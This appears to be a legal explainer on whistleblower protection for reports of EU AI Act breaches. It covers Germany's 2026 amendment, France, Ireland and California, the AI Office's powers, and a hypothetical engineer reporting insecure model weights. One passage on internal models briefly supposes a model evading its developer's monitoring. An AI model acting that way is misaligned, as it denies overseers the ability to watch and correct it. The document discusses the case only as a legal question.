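Germany's whistleblower act, the *Gesetz für einen besseren Schutz hinweisgebender Personen* (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2023), lists the breaches it covers in section 2, including breaches of the Digital Markets Act. In March 2026 the government sent the Bundestag, the German parliament, a bill to add breaches of the AI Act to the list. Parliament kept the wording, which is in Article 2 of the *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2026). The law appeared in the federal gazette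 on 28 July and took effect the next day, so express protection in Germany began four days before Article 87 applied.

Some German employees may have been protected earlier. Section 2 of the German whistleblower act already covered directly applicable EU laws with product safety and conformity requirements, and unlike the Directive, it does not limit that category to laws listed in an annex. AIWI's argument that the AI Act is a product safety law was therefore stronger in a German court than under the Directive, at least for AI systems. With the new entry, employees no longer have to win that argument.

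France's whistleblower law covers breaches of EU law in general, so France had no such list to amend. However, the law recognises a report to an EU body only if that body is competent to receive reports within the Directive's scope. Article 87 seems to have made the AI Office a valid recipient of reports from French employees on 2 August, without any new French law.

Ireland's law is also broad enough to cover the AI Act without an amendment. But when Koivula and Koch wrote their guide, Ireland had no "prescribed person" for AI, meaning a regulator designated to receive reports about it. A worker who preferred a national authority to the AI Office could go to the Protected Disclosures Commissioner, who acts as a general channel.

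### The engineer's case in September 2026

Suppose the engineer who found the shared password works in Munich and reports it through the AI Office's tool on 7 September 2026. Three weeks later her employer dismisses her, citing a reorganisation. A breach of Article 55 of the AI Act is enough for her to be protected in September, whereas in January her protection would have depended largely on whether the server also held personal data.

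The German act protects people who report to the competent EU bodies under the same conditions as those who use national channels. It also includes the Directive's presumption of retaliation, so the company has to justify the dismissal. If it fails, the dismissal is void, because German civil law voids acts that break a statutory ban. But the employee has to challenge the dismissal in the labour court within three weeks of receiving notice. An employee who waits for the AI Office's feedback, which can take three months, will miss that deadline.

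She can also claim damages. If the company had instead passed her over for promotion, she could claim money but not the promotion itself. The authorities can fine a person who retaliates up to €50,000 and a company up to €500,000, which is very little for a large AI developer.

The company might try to use an exclusion in section 5 of the act, which removes protection from reports containing information that affects national security or the state's essential security interests. The exclusion specifically mentions critical infrastructure, which can include large data centres in Germany. The company would still have to persuade a court that a shared password for its own model affected the state's essential interests, but the engineer would be wise to leave details of the data centre out of her report.

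The AI Office has no role in her dismissal case. AIWI notes in brackets that protection against retaliation comes from the "employment jurisdiction", but listing it among the channel's key features could suggest that the Office provides it. The Office can keep her name secret and investigate the password, but it cannot reinstate her or award her compensation, and Article 87 does not give it the power to fine a company for dismissing her. National courts and authorities are responsible for those tasks.

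The European Commission did little to explain this when the law changed. On its page about the tool, as of 24 August 2026, it promised a high standard of confidentiality and internal procedures to protect whistleblowers' identities, but did not mention retaliation, the gap in legal protection or the fact that the gap had closed. An insider who remembered the warning from November 2025 would not have learned from the page that her position had improved. The Commission may have hesitated to promise protection that varies by country, but it could have said that Article 87 now applied and told readers to check their national law.

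### A report in the gap and a dismissal after it

Suppose instead that the engineer reported in January 2026 and her employer found out only in September and then dismissed her. The German amendment has no transitional rule for earlier reports, so whether she is protected depends on the whistleblower act itself.

The company would argue that the act did not cover her report when she made it. The presumption of retaliation applies to a report "under this act", and in January the act did not mention the AI Act. The company could add that the test under the act is what a whistleblower reasonably believed at the time of the report, and that the Commission was then publicly warning that the Directive did not yet apply.

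The engineer has a good reply. The act protects a person if her information concerns breaches within its scope, or if she reasonably believed that it did when she reported. The first condition is not tied to the time of the report, and breaches of the AI Act were within the scope by September, so she can rely on it. The ban on retaliation also governs the employer's conduct, and this employer dismissed her after the amendment took effect. It could have read the law first, so applying the law to the dismissal would not be unfair. EU courts also usually apply a new rule immediately to the future effects of an existing situation.

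Her argument is probably the better one, but no court appears to have ruled on the point by early December 2026. Anyone who reported during the gap and still has her job could reduce the uncertainty by sending the AI Office a new report through the secure inbox, restating the breach if it continues. She would then have a dated report that clearly falls under the current law.

If the company had dismissed her in February, the amendment would probably not help her, because the dismissal was complete before the law changed. If the company then gave her a bad reference in October, that would be a new act, and she could try to challenge it separately.

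### A worker in California

Very little changed on 2 August 2026 for an engineer who does the same job in California under a Californian contract. She can use the tool, but the Directive still does not protect her.

In AIWI's comparison, Europeans report to the SEC, the US financial regulator, because they expect confidentiality and expertise and trust it to act. They may well expect the same confidentiality and expertise from the AI Office, but they have less reason to trust it to act, since the SEC has a long record of enforcement and the Office has barely begun enforcing.

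AIWI also points out that an American insider may qualify for SEC whistleblower protection if her information shows that the company materially misled its shareholders. A company that told investors its model weights were secure, while dozens of contractors shared one password, might fit that description. Reporting to the AI Office does not forfeit this protection, but it is not enough to secure it, because the US Supreme Court ruled in 2018 that the main federal law protecting SEC whistleblowers covers only people who have reported to the SEC. The Californian engineer would need to file a separate report with the SEC, preferably before her employer learned of the one in Brussels.

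California's AI law, SB 53, protects certain employees of frontier developers who report catastrophic risks to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority or the appropriate people inside the company. It does not cover reports to foreign regulators. So she may have legal protection if she tells an American authority about the password, but not if she tells the EU AI Office, even though the company has broken EU rules.

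Moving to Europe might change her position. The Future of Life Institute guide treats someone based in the EU as covered even on a non-EU contract. AIWI's page refers more narrowly to people with contracts under EU law. Koch co-wrote the guide and founded AIWI, so the difference may just be loose wording, but an American seconded to a Paris office should ask a lawyer before relying on the guide.

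### Models used only inside the company

A developer can use a new model in-house for months before release, for example to write code or run experiments. If a safety tester sees such a model evade the company's monitoring, it is still unclear whether she has a breach of the AI Act to report, because the Omnibus did not settle the question.

The first argument against coverage is that the Act excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. Under Recital 97, the duties for models also should not apply to models used purely for internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights.

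The same recital, however, states that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties. It then excludes models used only for research, development and prototyping before release. Article 52 also requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will meet the threshold for systemic risk, which can happen before release. The Act's rules for AI systems, as distinct from models, can also apply when a company puts a system into service for its own use in the EU. Those rules might cover an in-house coding assistant in Munich, but almost certainly not the same assistant in San Francisco. Even in Munich, few of them would restrict the assistant unless its use was high-risk or prohibited.

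The uncertainty helps the tester in one respect. She needs only reasonable grounds to believe that the law covers her report, and that is easier to show when specialists disagree about what the law covers. Her position would be stronger if she could connect the internal problem to a model already on the market, for instance by showing that both models run on the same badly secured servers.

### What the AI Office can do with a report

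Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to use its powers over model providers, so it can now act on the whistleblower reports it receives. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August.

Such requests give insiders something new to report, because a provider can be fined just for giving the Office incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. If the Munich engineer's company replied that only a few named employees could access the weights, she would know the answer was false, and her report would concern a breach committed after Article 87 began to apply.

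The Omnibus gave the Office stronger powers over the AI systems it supervises, such as a model developer's own chatbot. Officials can enter a company's premises in the EU, copy its records, seal rooms and question staff. The Office can order a company to keep documents, which matters if an insider warns that someone is about to delete them. It can also impose penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day a company refuses to comply.

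The Act's articles on model providers contain no comparable power to enter premises. For models, the Office depends on documents, technical access and what people tell it, so insiders are probably most valuable there.

Stronger enforcement also brings a risk for whistleblowers. A company under investigation over an AI system has a right to see the Office's file. That right does not cover confidential information, but the Omnibus allows the Office to disclose any information needed to prove an infringement. If an insider's memo is the only proof, the Office may have to choose between protecting the insider and proving the infringement.

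A shortage of staff may limit the Office more than its legal powers do. In 2025 the Commission said the Office had more than 125 staff, but many of them worked on research funding and innovation policy instead of enforcement. The Omnibus eases the shortage somewhat for the Office's work on AI systems by letting it appoint outside experts and auditors, ask national authorities to investigate on its behalf, and recover its costs from companies that break the rules. These measures don't guarantee that someone with the right expertise will be free to read the engineer's report when it arrives.
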